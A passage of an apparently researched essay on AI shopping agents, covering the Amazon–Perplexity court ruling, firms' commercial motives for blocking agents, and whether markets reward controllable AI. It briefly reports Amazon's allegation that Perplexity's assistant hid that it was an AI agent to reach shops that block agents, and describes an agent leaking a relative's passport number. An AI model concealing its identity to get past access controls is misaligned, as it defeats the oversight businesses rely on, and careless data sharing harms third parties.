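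Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not choose the best product or price. The court found this evidence of harm weak and abstract, and said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The appeals court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

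The decision concerned two anti-hacking laws and left open claims based on Amazon's terms of service. It doesn't force Amazon to accept agents, and Constantin reports that Amazon was still stopping them from buying in November. A bank could also use the court's reasoning against users, by arguing that if the user is the one who visits the shop, the user is also the one who buys, although the ruling doesn't decide that.

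These companies also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said that the airline doesn't want a new intermediary between itself and its customers, according to Cross. Perplexity accuses Amazon of protecting its own AI tools and advertising, according to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026). Banks could lose cheap deposits if agents moved savings to better accounts. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in the UK, according to The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026). The security risks are real, but a block doesn't show how large they are, because a bank could want to block agents even if they never made a mistake.

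### Do markets reward controllable AI?

Agents' payments offer some support for the optimistic view that companies will make AI controllable because customers and business partners won't accept anything else. OpenAI required approval for every purchase when it launched its wallet, and Schwab lets AI models in only through channels it controls. A developer that wants its agent to shop widely has good reason to make it identifiable and easy to limit.

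The evidence is mixed, though. Robinhood attracts customers by removing approvals, and OpenAI plans to relax them. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent, and an agent that doesn't can get into shops that block agents that do. Businesses also demand some of the control for themselves. Schwab, for example, decides what an agent may do in a client's account instead of letting the client decide.

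Customers can reward careful agents only if they can recognize them, which is hard without published error rates. Published dispute rates, or a rule that makes platforms pay for mistakes, would make an agent's commercial success a much better sign of how careful it is.

Mistaken purchases are also unusually easy to remedy. They usually have a price, a date and a known seller, and card networks already have a system for shifting the loss to someone else. Even if that system led developers to build careful shopping agents, markets might not do the same for harms without a price. Courts can award damages for an injury, but this often takes years and doesn't undo the injury.

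Some of the people harmed may not be customers. For example, an agent booking a family trip may give a cousin's passport number to a dishonest travel site. The cousin never chose the agent and can't punish its maker by switching to another agent. If the trip goes well, the user has no grounds to dispute the charge, and the cousin may never learn where the leak came from.
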